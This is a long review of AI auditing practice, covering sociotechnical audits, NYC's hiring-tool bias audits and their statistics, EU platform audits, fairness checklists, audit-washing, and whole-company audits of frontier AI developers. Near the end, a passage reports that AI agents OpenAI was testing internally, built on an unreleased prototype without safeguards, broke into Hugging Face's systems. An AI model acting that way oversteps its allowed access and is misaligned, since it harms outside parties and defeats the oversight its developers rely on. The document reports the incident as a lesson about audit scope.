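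A sociotechnical audit can also reach a verdict without measuring the software's accuracy. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (Radiya-Dixit, 2022), from the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, sets out a scorecard of minimum ethical and legal standards for police use of facial recognition in England and Wales. The report applied it to three trials: live facial recognition by South Wales Police and by London's Metropolitan Police, and a mobile phone version in South Wales. It found that all three failed. Police could fail these standards by using the software unlawfully, even if it recognised every group equally well. The verdict depends on accepting the standards, though, and some are ethical judgements that police forces may well dispute.

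### The joints between components

Several of these faults occur where one part of a system meets another. In Barcelona, this is where the analyst takes over from the search software, and at Centennial, it is where a probability becomes a category. Aviation auditors have examined such connections since the 1960s in system integration audits, which check how components, systems and people work together.

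*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) illustrates the danger with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to handle the resulting errors.

The researchers searched for AI audits that examine integration and sorted them by the kind of connection studied. An auditor might check whether patient records reach a diagnostic model in the right format, which concerns two components of one system. She might also study how doctors use the model's recommendations to decide whom to treat first. If a second model predicts risk from a chatbot's summaries of patient records, she has to examine the connection between the two AI systems.

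About 2,800 documents remained after duplicates and retracted papers were removed, and only 58 of them qualified. That share is only a rough guide, because the search ended in November 2024, many of the 2,800 were not about AI audits, and few researchers use the term "system integration". About two-thirds of the 58 propose a method without applying an existing one, and 69% assess ordinary technical performance. Six assess whether the parts are compatible, five whether a process has everything it needs, and four whether someone has clear authority to oversee or overrule the system.

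Some papers that claim to audit a system measure only the model. Davis and colleagues cite, as an example, a study of software that diagnoses melanoma. The study reported measures such as sensitivity, the share of real cancers the model detects. If a doctor ignored the software's warning, the patient would go untreated, but the sensitivity figure would not change.

Connections between two AI systems get the least attention, although many products now run on a general-purpose model from another company. Fewer than 30% of the documents concern general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI. These usually examine the original model or the finished product, and the two companies rarely work together to trace a fault between the model and the product.

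### Time, cooperation and single cases

Audits of this kind can find faults that no test of the model would reveal, but they take a long time. Galdón-Clavell's data ended almost four years before her paper appeared, and McConvey and colleagues published a study in 2026 of students from 2019 and earlier. The software, the staff and the applicants may all have changed since. The Gender Shades researchers, by contrast, could repeat their outside test after 15 months.

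The auditors also depended on organisations that were willing to open their records. Those organisations may be more careful than the ones that refuse, so the published cases may understate how serious problems usually are. Even when an agency cooperated, the auditor did not always get full access. TalentClue's vendor did not share its matching method with Barcelona Activa or the auditor. Davis and colleagues describe a similar problem in an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, where outside partners had supplied some of the data and models.

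A study of one agency or college can't show how common a fault is. Galdón-Clavell argues that AI-assisted decisions usually show a gap between overall results and the results at each step, which is plausible, but a single case can't establish it. It is also unknown whether these audits lead to better systems. Kim and colleagues say that finding out would require following organisations over time and comparing teams that use their procedure with teams that don't.

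The trouble with vendors is stronger evidence because different auditors found it in different countries. It also has a fairly practical remedy. Galdón-Clavell wants public agencies to demand the documents and data for an independent audit before they use a vendor's system, and the Dutch auditors want written agreements with suppliers and continuing checks that they comply. An agency has much more leverage over a vendor before it signs the contract than after an auditor finds a problem.

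## What audits required by law have found

Many of the audits described so far depended on an outsider's initiative or an organisation's goodwill. A law can instead make companies pay for an audit, and researchers have studied the results of two such laws. New York City requires a narrow numerical audit of hiring tools, and the European Union requires a much broader audit of the largest online platforms.

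### New York City's audit of hiring tools

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote for jobs in the city. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may use such software only if it has had a bias audit within the past year and they have published information about the audit and notified candidates. The auditor must be independent, and fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

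These duties fall on employers and employment agencies, not vendors, largely because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. If the invented supermarket chain says that its recruiters give the tool's score no more weight than work experience, it can conclude that the law does not apply.

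If the tool selects candidates or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates each demographic group's selection rate. If it scores candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. She then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get the group's impact ratio. She does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

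The median may not reflect how an employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women's selection rate is a third of men's.

The audit does not have to cover disability, age, pregnancy or religion, and it does not test whether high scorers do the job well. One critic wrote in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* that bias cannot be judged without asking whether the scores are valid. Cen and Alur point out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool with a very low ratio as long as it publishes the result.

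### How uncertain an impact ratio is

Suppose the hiring tool selects 60 of 200 applicants from one group and 12 of 50 from another. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the impact ratio is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. Selecting one fewer applicant from the smaller group would lower the ratio to 0.73, and selecting one more would raise it to 0.87.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying ratios that are reasonably compatible with the result. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio:

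$$\ln(0.80) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{12}-\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{60}-\frac{1}{200}} = -0.22 \pm 0.54$$

Converting back from logarithms gives an interval of about 0.47 to 1.37. The tool might select people from the smaller group less than half as often as people from the larger one, or over a third more often. The interval narrows slowly as the number of applicants grows:

| Selected from larger group | Selected from smaller group | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
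|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 | 12 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.47 to 1.37 |
| 600 of 2,000 | 120 of 500 | 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.95 |
| 6,000 of 20,000 | 1,200 of 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

A pass mark of 0.80 for the ratio of two groups' selection rates would misclassify many tools with few applicants. With groups of 200 and 50 applicants, a tool that selects 30% of both groups in the long run would fall below 0.80 nearly one time in five. A tool with a true ratio of 0.70 would pass about one time in three.

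A regulator could take the interval into account, but would then have to decide whether a tool passes when its interval includes 0.80. If it does, the tool in the example could select as few as six of the 50 and still pass. If it doesn't, even a tool that selected exactly 30% of each group would fail, because its interval would start at about 0.62.

The published tables must at least give the number of applicants in every category, so readers can calculate a confidence interval. JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules* notes that some samples in the city's own example tables are as small as four people, and advises caution with ratios calculated from such small samples.

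### Searching for the audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers about anything the students had missed. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Eleven employers had published both.

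These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. If the researchers found no audit for an employer, it may not use a covered tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may have hidden the report deep in its website. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether the others had to. Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Most employers in the sample also hire Cornell graduates, and they may use different tools from those that hire warehouse staff.

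Employers also have a reason to keep a bad result private. The law does not penalise a low impact ratio, but a rejected applicant or the federal employment regulator could use it as evidence of discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. One employer had removed its report before the search began, and an archived copy showed impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

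The researchers found 13 different reports, in which only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. If employers withhold their worst results, the published ratios make the tools look fairer than they are.

### What auditors say about the work

Interviews with auditors support this suspicion. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. According to Wright and colleagues, several interviewees said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule.

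Getting data was a common problem. Employers must provide an audit, but vendors often hold the data, and some refused to release it or relied on confidentiality agreements. Some employers had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and concluded that their tools could not be biased. One had no data on sex and assumed its applicants were half men and half women, like the American population. Auditors also reported that people in the industry guess sex and ethnicity from names, although the rules prohibit this.

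One interviewee said that the guidance on choosing data was so loose that an auditor could easily pick records that gave "stellar results". The same person objected to comparing every group with whichever group has the highest rate. Auditors have traditionally chosen the groups to compare before looking at the data. The highest rate may be partly due to chance, and using it as the benchmark would then make the other groups' ratios look worse than they should.

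The auditors also disagreed about independence. Some refused to advise clients on fixing problems because they would then be judging their own work. Others sold such advice alongside the audit, and in some early audits, one department of an employer audited another. Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. They did not interview every auditor with published work, but the complaints about vendors match what auditors found in Barcelona and the Netherlands.

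### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. New York City keeps no central list, so a team of six spent hundreds of hours searching websites and copying out tables. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Each audit covered a single tool, used for a single type of job if the report specified one.

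In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with Wright and colleagues' results, which seem much more favourable, because the two studies counted different things. An audit has ratios for many groups, so it has many chances to include a low one. Wright and colleagues' reports had about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 2% chance of being low, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio.

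Gerchick and colleagues found low ratios only in comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. Of the group-level comparisons that included a low ratio, 41% had a non-White group's rate below four-fifths of the White group's. The rest showed less of a pattern.

Missing information makes even the better ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some applicants whose race or sex the auditor did not know, and in several these outnumbered the applicants with known details. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far a group's selection rate could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

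$$\frac{s}{n+x} \leq \text{selection rate} \leq \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Here n is the number of applicants known to be in the group, s is the number of those whom the tool selected, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. In the invented example, n is 50 and s is 12. If another 25 applicants did not give their ethnicity, the smaller group's selection rate could be anywhere from 16% to 49%. With the larger group's rate still at 30%, the impact ratio could range from 0.53 to 1.64.

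With this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the share would be 28%. The true share depends on who declines to answer questions about race and sex, and the audits do not record this.

Some of the results have little to do with the tool's real applicants. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used it. One audit generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Auditors may also pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to contain results from the same analyses of tools sold by HireVue. Pooling is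 legal and gives larger samples, but it can hide an employer with an unusually strict cut-off. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not tell which job the tool was for.

Vendors sometimes described these audits far too confidently. One wrote that an audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public report did not give the number of applicants in each group.

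### The state's review of enforcement

New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP had relied on complaints, which is a weak basis for enforcing this law because applicants rarely know what software rejected them. Those who did complain might not have reached the agency, since operators at the city's 311 helpline sent 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the wrong place.

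DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, though some of these might turn out to be lawful. The auditors said the gap arose partly because DCWP's staff had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The difference suggests that an employer could post a faulty audit with little risk that anyone would object.

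### The European Union's audits of online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must check whether the company complies with a long list of legal duties, including how it assesses and reduces risks to children, public health and elections. Under rules the European Commission adopted in 2023, auditors must provide reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels accountants use. Their evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but the rules set no numerical threshold for most of what they judge.

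Solarova and colleagues studied four of the first reports, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which run to about 180 pages in total. EY audited the first three platforms and KPMG audited TikTok. The researchers compared how the auditors checked three duties: giving users control over recommendations, not showing minors adverts based on profiling, and not using sensitive data, such as political opinions or health, to target adverts.

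| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| No profiling-based adverts for minors | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in identifying minors, without figures | Accepted the age that users gave | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of an open Commission case |
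| No targeting with sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for their data | Tested whether the platform blocked adverts with banned keywords |

Several of these checks test whether a safeguard exists without testing whether it works. A platform can remove "diabetes" from its menu of targeting options, but its software can still learn to show a diabetes advert to people who watch videos about insulin. An auditor who checks only the menu would miss this. Relying on a user's stated age is also weak, because a 13-year-old can claim to be 18.

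Solarova and colleagues noticed that the auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence reached less favourable conclusions. KPMG said it could not establish whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the year, and did not give TikTok a clean result. EY gave YouTube a positive conclusion on minors without publishing its method or error rate. The reports for Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the platforms differ. Differences between the platforms' audit results might therefore reflect how candid the auditors were about their evidence.

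The comparison is limited because Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports. The confidential annexes may contain technical tests that would justify some of EY's conclusions. The comparison also covers only three duties from the first year of audits, and the reports may be stronger on others.

Critics blame many of these audits' shortcomings on methods that accountants developed for ledgers and approval procedures. The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits. It allows them to inspect records, watch procedures, question staff, confirm information with third parties and repeat procedures themselves. These methods suit controls that work the same way every day, but a recommender system changes as it learns from new data.

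However, the standard is probably not the main obstacle. It allows auditors to carry out a procedure again, which could include running test accounts. EY's before-and-after comparison on YouTube was a simple test of that kind, and the auditors could have done more under the same standard.

### Adding tests of behaviour

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to add tests with simulated users. To check whether a platform profiles minors for advertising, auditors would create one set of accounts with stated ages of 14 to 17 and another with stated ages of 18 to 25. They would give each account an interest, such as gaming or fitness, and build up its history by searching for and watching videos about that interest. They would then run all the accounts for up to an hour a day for 20 days and count the adverts related to each account's interest.

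This would be much better evidence than a look at the settings page, and the auditor could repeat it throughout the year. But the proposed rule for interpreting the results could wrongly fail or wrongly clear a platform. If minors do not see significantly fewer personalised adverts than adults, Solarova and colleagues would conclude that the platform profiles minors. With only a few accounts, the difference might not reach statistical significance even if the platform never profiled minors. If minors saw half as many personalised adverts as adults, a large test would find a significant difference and clear the platform, although the law bans such adverts for minors altogether.

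A better test might be to give minors' accounts different interests and check whether the adverts match them. The auditor would still have to exclude adverts that match the video on screen, since a platform can choose those without profiling anyone.

Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that auditors have to build separate software for each platform, and that other researchers often cannot reproduce the results. They see tests with fake accounts as an addition to the broad audit, because auditors cannot use them to learn about a platform's security or who makes its decisions.

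### What a narrow audit and a broad audit each miss

New York's fixed formula lets outsiders catch mistakes. An impact ratio should never exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate. Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, so they could tell that auditors were interpreting the comparison group differently. Nobody can check EY's "reasonable accuracy" this way because it came with no numbers.

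The formula also encourages the auditor to stop once she has filled in the table. At the Barcelona employment agency, the overall hiring figures did not show the gaps in shortlisting for full-time and better-paid jobs. An auditor who pooled all the jobs, as New York allows, could have reported a ratio near 1 and missed those gaps. An auditor with a broader remit would have had a reason to ask how analysts chose their search terms, though she might still have missed the problem if she had accepted a written policy as the answer.

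New York's rules allow a broader audit, since the text in ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* lists what an audit must calculate "at a minimum". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* adapts a wider type of audit to the New York law because its authors consider numbers alone insufficient to prevent discrimination. Its criteria are based partly on their experience of assessing ethical risks. Some of the published reports also go beyond the required ratios. But the employer pays for the audit, and an employer that only wants to comply has little reason to buy more than the minimum.

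The broad European audit has a similar incentive problem, since the platform chooses and pays its auditor. Neither law gives the auditor a strong reason to look for faults.

### What defenders say

Most of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed liked the aim of Local Law 144 but thought the law worked badly. One saw it as a first attempt, which is always bad but has to come before better ones.

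Defenders can point to some effects inside companies. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients had started to document their AI systems and talk about responsible use. Another said clients who had shared little data gave full access once the first results suggested a problem. Wright and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure outcomes and ask whether they need these tools. One employer told them it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York. Dropping the tools does not necessarily reduce discrimination, because human recruiters may be more biased than the software, and the law does not require anyone to measure their bias.

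Another argument for publication is that applicants and regulators could use a published impact ratio in a discrimination case, although this prospect also discourages employers from publishing. Wright and colleagues suggest giving employers less discretion over whether the law applies to them and setting a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. They also note that no federal body has offered employers legal protection for results they publish under a local law. Such protection might persuade more employers to publish, but it would make the results less useful to applicants as evidence.

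Solarova and colleagues warn that overly rigid standards might not fit different platforms and new designs, which is a reason to leave auditors some room for judgement. But auditors can use different methods and still publish their error rates, sample sizes and reasons. Publishing these would address many of the weaknesses in the first European reports.

Early reports may well improve as auditors gain experience, and Solarova and colleagues expect later European audits to develop. The evidence from New York's second year is mixed. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those follow-ups seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. They recommend a public archive of all audits, in a standard format and with old versions preserved, which would make it much easier to see whether the reports are improving.

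Enforcement is more likely to improve. DLA Piper reports that DCWP accepted most of the State Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. DCWP has also gained staff, money and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). A demonstration could reveal how much weight recruiters give to a score. That weight determines whether the law applies, and published impact ratios don't measure it.

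## What surveys and interviews show about checklists

In a checklist review, an auditor confirms that listed items are present, without testing whether they work or whether the list is the right one. In some of the first European platform audits, auditors came close to this by confirming only that a setting existed. Interviews with developers and surveys of the field help explain why reviews stop there and suggest when a checklist is worth having.

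### Questions a document can answer

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, commissioned a checklist for inspecting AI systems that process personal data. Galdon Clavell (2023), in *Checklist for AI Auditing*, sets out more than a hundred questions for the inspector. (She later audited the Barcelona employment agency. The checklist gives her views, not necessarily the Board's.)

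The inspector looks for eight kinds of document, including a data protection impact assessment and any data-sharing agreements, and marks each one as available, unavailable or not applicable. The questions come on top of this. Some of them, applied to the invented hiring tool, show how far paperwork can take her:

| Question, paraphrased | What a document can settle | What needs another kind of check |
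|---|---|---|
| Does the documentation give the tool's name, version and date? | The whole question | Whether this version is the one scoring applicants |
| Has the firm appointed a data protection officer? | The whole question | Whether managers respect the officer's independence (interviews) |
| Does the test plan include white-box testing? | The whole question | Whether anyone ran the tests (logs) |
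| Does the firm know the tool's rates of false positives and false negatives? | That a report gives the rates | Whether the rates are correct (a new test on labelled CVs) |
| Has the firm analysed whether the tool treats people differently by protected traits? | That an analysis exists | Whether the tool does so (paired CVs) |
| Do people supervise the results to keep them free of bias? | That a written procedure exists | How often recruiters overrule a score (logs or observation) |

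Many of the questions are about whether the firm has defined, documented or analysed something, so it could truthfully answer "yes" to the one about error rates even if those rates were very high.

In addition to the paperwork, Galdon Clavell requires the inspector to define the groups at risk of discrimination, test the system's outputs against known answers, examine the training data and calculate measures such as the ratio of two groups' selection rates. In an optional "adversarial audit", the inspector then collects evidence independently, for example through fake profiles or interviews with users. Galdon Clavell strongly recommends this step for high-risk systems, partly because it can reveal whether the developers' information was complete and accurate. The full process goes well beyond a checklist review, but an inspector who is short of time can fill in the answers, run a few calculations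 on data the firm supplies and skip the adversarial audit.

An audit can be narrow even when its checklist is long. The risk taxonomy that Galdón-Clavell used in Barcelona has twelve categories, including privacy, security and governance, but the terms of her funding restricted the audit to bias and fairness.

### What developers say

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) draws on work with 48 people from 12 technology companies, mostly product managers, data scientists and engineers. The researchers held 14 interviews, drafted a fairness checklist and revised it over two rounds of workshops. Participants marked which items would be easy or hard for their teams and reacted to storyboards of how a team might use the checklist.

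Fairness work in these companies depended mostly on individuals who happened to care about it. It had no fixed place in the schedule, so anyone who raised a problem seemed to be holding up the product. One participant described being "this annoying squeaky wheel", and others worried about their careers. Participants hoped a checklist would give everyone a legitimate time to object. Accessibility for people with disabilities offered a precedent. One participant said teams used to ship products despite accessibility problems but began to delay releases after the company introduced formal checks.

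The participants also had doubts. Some expected teams to game any list that set numerical targets. One remembered colleagues who had ticked off a security checklist and wrongly assumed their product was secure.

Asking a wide range of affected people for their views and monitoring fairness after launch seemed to be especially hard checklist items to carry out. After launch, teams typically tracked measures such as speed and revenue but not fairness, even if they had tested for it beforehand. A team in a hurry would probably skip these two items first, although they would reveal the most about a system's effect on people.

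The study records people's hopes and fears, and the researchers had not yet tried the finished checklist with teams. They also recruited partly through referrals, which may have brought in people who already cared about fairness.

*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) studied how practitioners use fairness toolkits, which are software libraries that calculate fairness measures and can adjust a model to improve them. The researchers interviewed 30 people who build or evaluate machine-learning models and watched them work on a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Twenty of them already knew one of two popular toolkits. The other ten did the task without a toolkit, took a tutorial on one, and then did a similar task with it.

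The toolkit helped the newcomers notice unfairness. Before the tutorial they did not think about it on their own, and afterwards they compared measures and considered how to fix problems. But many participants used the toolkit uncritically. They calculated every measure it offered without asking what each one meant, or accepted a model once it reached a threshold they had often picked arbitrarily.

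| Experience with algorithmic fairness | Participants | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 |
| Some | 9 | 4 |
| Extensive | 11 | 2 |

One participant said that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox". Balayn and colleagues saw no sign that the toolkits made people more or less likely to consider harms outside the fairness measures, such as those caused by a system whose purpose is harmful.

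The groups are small, and the software may not be the only reason the newcomers improved. They had just spent part of the session answering questions about harm, and some credited that conversation more than the toolkit. All ten participants who had learned about fairness through closer contact with researchers or multidisciplinary teams chose measures that suited the case. This fits the hope of Madaio and colleagues that a checklist would help mainly by getting a team to talk.

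*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a review of 27 AI ethics toolkits, found that they largely present ethics as technical work for individual engineers, even though they call for wider participation.

### What auditors and researchers look at

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to AI audits, received 152 survey responses and interviewed leading figures in the field. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, so the survey results partly reflect what researchers and campaigners want from audits. The recommendations include clear standards, publication of the main findings for peer review, standard ways to report real incidents of harm, and a role for the people most likely to be harmed. A reviewer who checks only a company's documents would miss most of the evidence about harm that incident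 reports and affected people could provide.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* describes two audits of hiring software which show that examining the technology more closely does not settle doubts about independence. The consultancy ORCAA reviewed HireVue's documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. Critics faulted HireVue for misrepresenting the results and for requiring readers to accept a confidentiality agreement before seeing the report. The pymetrics audit went much deeper, with auditors examining the code and testing it on deliberately biased data. Critics still objected when pymetrics marketed this as a "third-party audit", because the company had paid for the study and several of its employees had co-authored it.

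Academic audits rarely look beyond the technology. Of the 337 abstracts that Birhane and colleagues analysed, only 15 came from audits of the wider "ecosystem". A third of those 15 mentioned accountability, compared with 14% of the abstracts on products, models and algorithms and 9% of those on datasets. But whether an abstract mentions accountability is only a rough sign of the audit's purpose.

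Broad audits can also be less effective. Birhane and colleagues found that audits had more effect when they named a specific target and made specific demands, and they cite critics who thought ORCAA's report on HireVue was too general to support such demands. A precise checklist item that a company clearly fails may achieve more than a long discussion of its culture.

Researchers who invent new measures have a similar preference for the technology. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 computing papers. They recorded which part of a system each one examines:

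| Part of the system | Share of measures (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 57.3 | Stereotyped associations between words inside a language model |
| Output | 42.6 | Share of generated sentences that contain offensive content |
| Interaction with users | 25.4 | How often people follow the system's suggestions |
| Data | 16.2 | How prominently different groups appear in training images |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some measures cover several parts. Most measures of a whole system concerned sustainability, such as total energy use.

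Rismani and colleagues found that only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave a criterion discussed where to set the threshold. Auditors who use the other measures have to supply their own standard. The researchers also found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced.

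The count includes measures that researchers had proposed, which may differ from those auditors use. The search covered only computing papers and ended in early 2024, so the results contain little about newer measures for chatbots and AI agents.

### The argument against checklists

A checklist that every firm can complete will tend to favor items that are easy to document. A firm can easily produce an appointment letter for a data protection officer, but proof that its recruiters don't rely too heavily on a score is expensive and open to dispute. The evidence for this tendency is indirect, but Rismani and colleagues describe much the same habit in research, where convenience, precedent and the available tools often determine what people measure.

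Once a checklist exists, people start to treat the presence of a safeguard as evidence that it works. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, by Goodman and Trehu, gives an example from privacy. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. The assessor compares the programme with the company's own goals, which is less demanding than an audit against an outside standard. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, but during the same period it lost several court rulings, including some that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

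A checklist also cannot include a harm that nobody has thought of. The American health-care program, which predicted cost as intended, could have passed a review of its documents. Galdon Clavell's checklist includes a question about whether developers have justified their main assumptions, but to see a problem with the answer, a reviewer would have had to know that cost is a poor measure of illness in Black patients. Open-ended questions help only if the person answering them has the relevant knowledge.

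Finally, a passing result reassures people who never see how little the reviewer checked. Goodman and Trehu use the term "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that give false assurance about problematic or illegal practices, letting a company get credit for work it hasn't done. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns of a similar problem with certificates of environmental and social responsibility, which can become "cheap talk" because it is unclear what the auditors are certifying.

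The accounting scholar Michael Power made a broader version of this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing in Britain. He wrote that auditors increasingly examined an organisation's systems of control and paid less attention to the work itself. Organisations then changed their habits to become easier to audit. Power called such audits "rituals of verification", which can reassure people whether or not the work has improved.

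This argument is strongest against reviewers who accept a "yes" without checking it. It explains less about Goodman and Trehu's main case study, the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018, because those auditors did more than tick boxes. Led by a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, they published an 89-page report in 2020 that sharply criticised the company's decisions on hate speech and voter suppression. Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all. According to the German Marshall Fund paper, the audit followed no predetermined standard and nothing obliged Facebook to act on it. A checklist could have supplied the standard, but it could not have forced Facebook to change.

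### When a checklist helps

An auditor usually learns more from a "no" on a checklist than from a "yes". A firm that cannot produce logs almost certainly cannot reconstruct past decisions, and an auditor can find this out in minutes. A reviewer at the Barcelona employment agency who asked for records of the analysts' search terms would have found none. She could also have found, with a quick count, that 24% of entries did not record the candidate's sex, which limits any later test for bias.

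A fixed list also makes organisations easier to compare. The Dutch national auditors went beyond a checklist in their review, but they applied one list of requirements to nine very different government algorithms, so they could easily count the same omissions across them. This would have been hard if they had designed a new investigation for each agency.

The idea that a checklist gives staff grounds to speak up has some support from medicine. Madaio and colleagues cite research in which nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced surgical checklists, and surgeons were more likely to listen. But airline crews misused checklists in several crashes in the 1980s, and researchers later found that aircraft manufacturers often wrote the lists and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots skipped items that seemed redundant, or ran several together, and missed critical actions.

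Developers in the workshops wanted the list to fit the points at which a team already pauses, managers to treat it as a priority, and each team to be able to adapt it. Madaio, Chen and colleagues, who later studied how teams adapt such a list, note in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that resources designed for every use can lack the detail people need to apply them. The workshop checklist avoids numerical thresholds and asks teams to "scrutinize" their plans and define their own fairness criteria. The published version, *AI Fairness Checklist* by Madaio, Stark and colleagues, also warns that a team can miss harm to, say, older Black women if it considers age, race and gender separately.

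A list that every team adapts is not much use for comparing teams, and a regulator can't easily enforce an instruction to scrutinize something. A company probably needs an adaptable list for its own discussions, while outside auditors need a short fixed one and enough time to test a sample of the answers. The interviews support only the use within companies, because the participants built AI systems and did not audit them. Even for that use, they support only claims about better conversations and more awareness, since neither set of interviews measured whether the finished systems did less harm.

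## Reviews of whole AI companies

An auditor can verify every answer on a checklist about one product and still misjudge the company that makes it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, to assess the company as a whole. An auditor may still examine a single model but should explain what the result means for the company's overall risk.

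They give three main reasons for reviewing whole companies. The risk depends on how a developer's models, internal software and procedures work together. Many of the systems and decisions that matter are secret and change quickly. Auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest, often without realising it. A model can also cause harm even if the company never releases it, for example when staff use it for their own work.

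The proposed audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms that develop as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered all of them except incidents that did little harm or involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars. This is a fairly weak test, because past incidents can't show whether the list covers disasters that haven't happened yet. The list also leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise.

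### Four ways to misjudge a company

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an auditor can make an abstraction error when she judges a company by one of its parts.

An auditor may examine a system that does not represent the company's other systems. A developer might run a public chatbot, a version with fewer restrictions for one large customer, and an unreleased model that its engineers use to write code. A good result for the chatbot is weak evidence about the other two. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The main model involved was an unreleased research prototype, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), and the agents ran without the kind of safeguards that OpenAI's public products have. An audit of those products would not have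 covered the prototype or shown that the agents lacked such safeguards.

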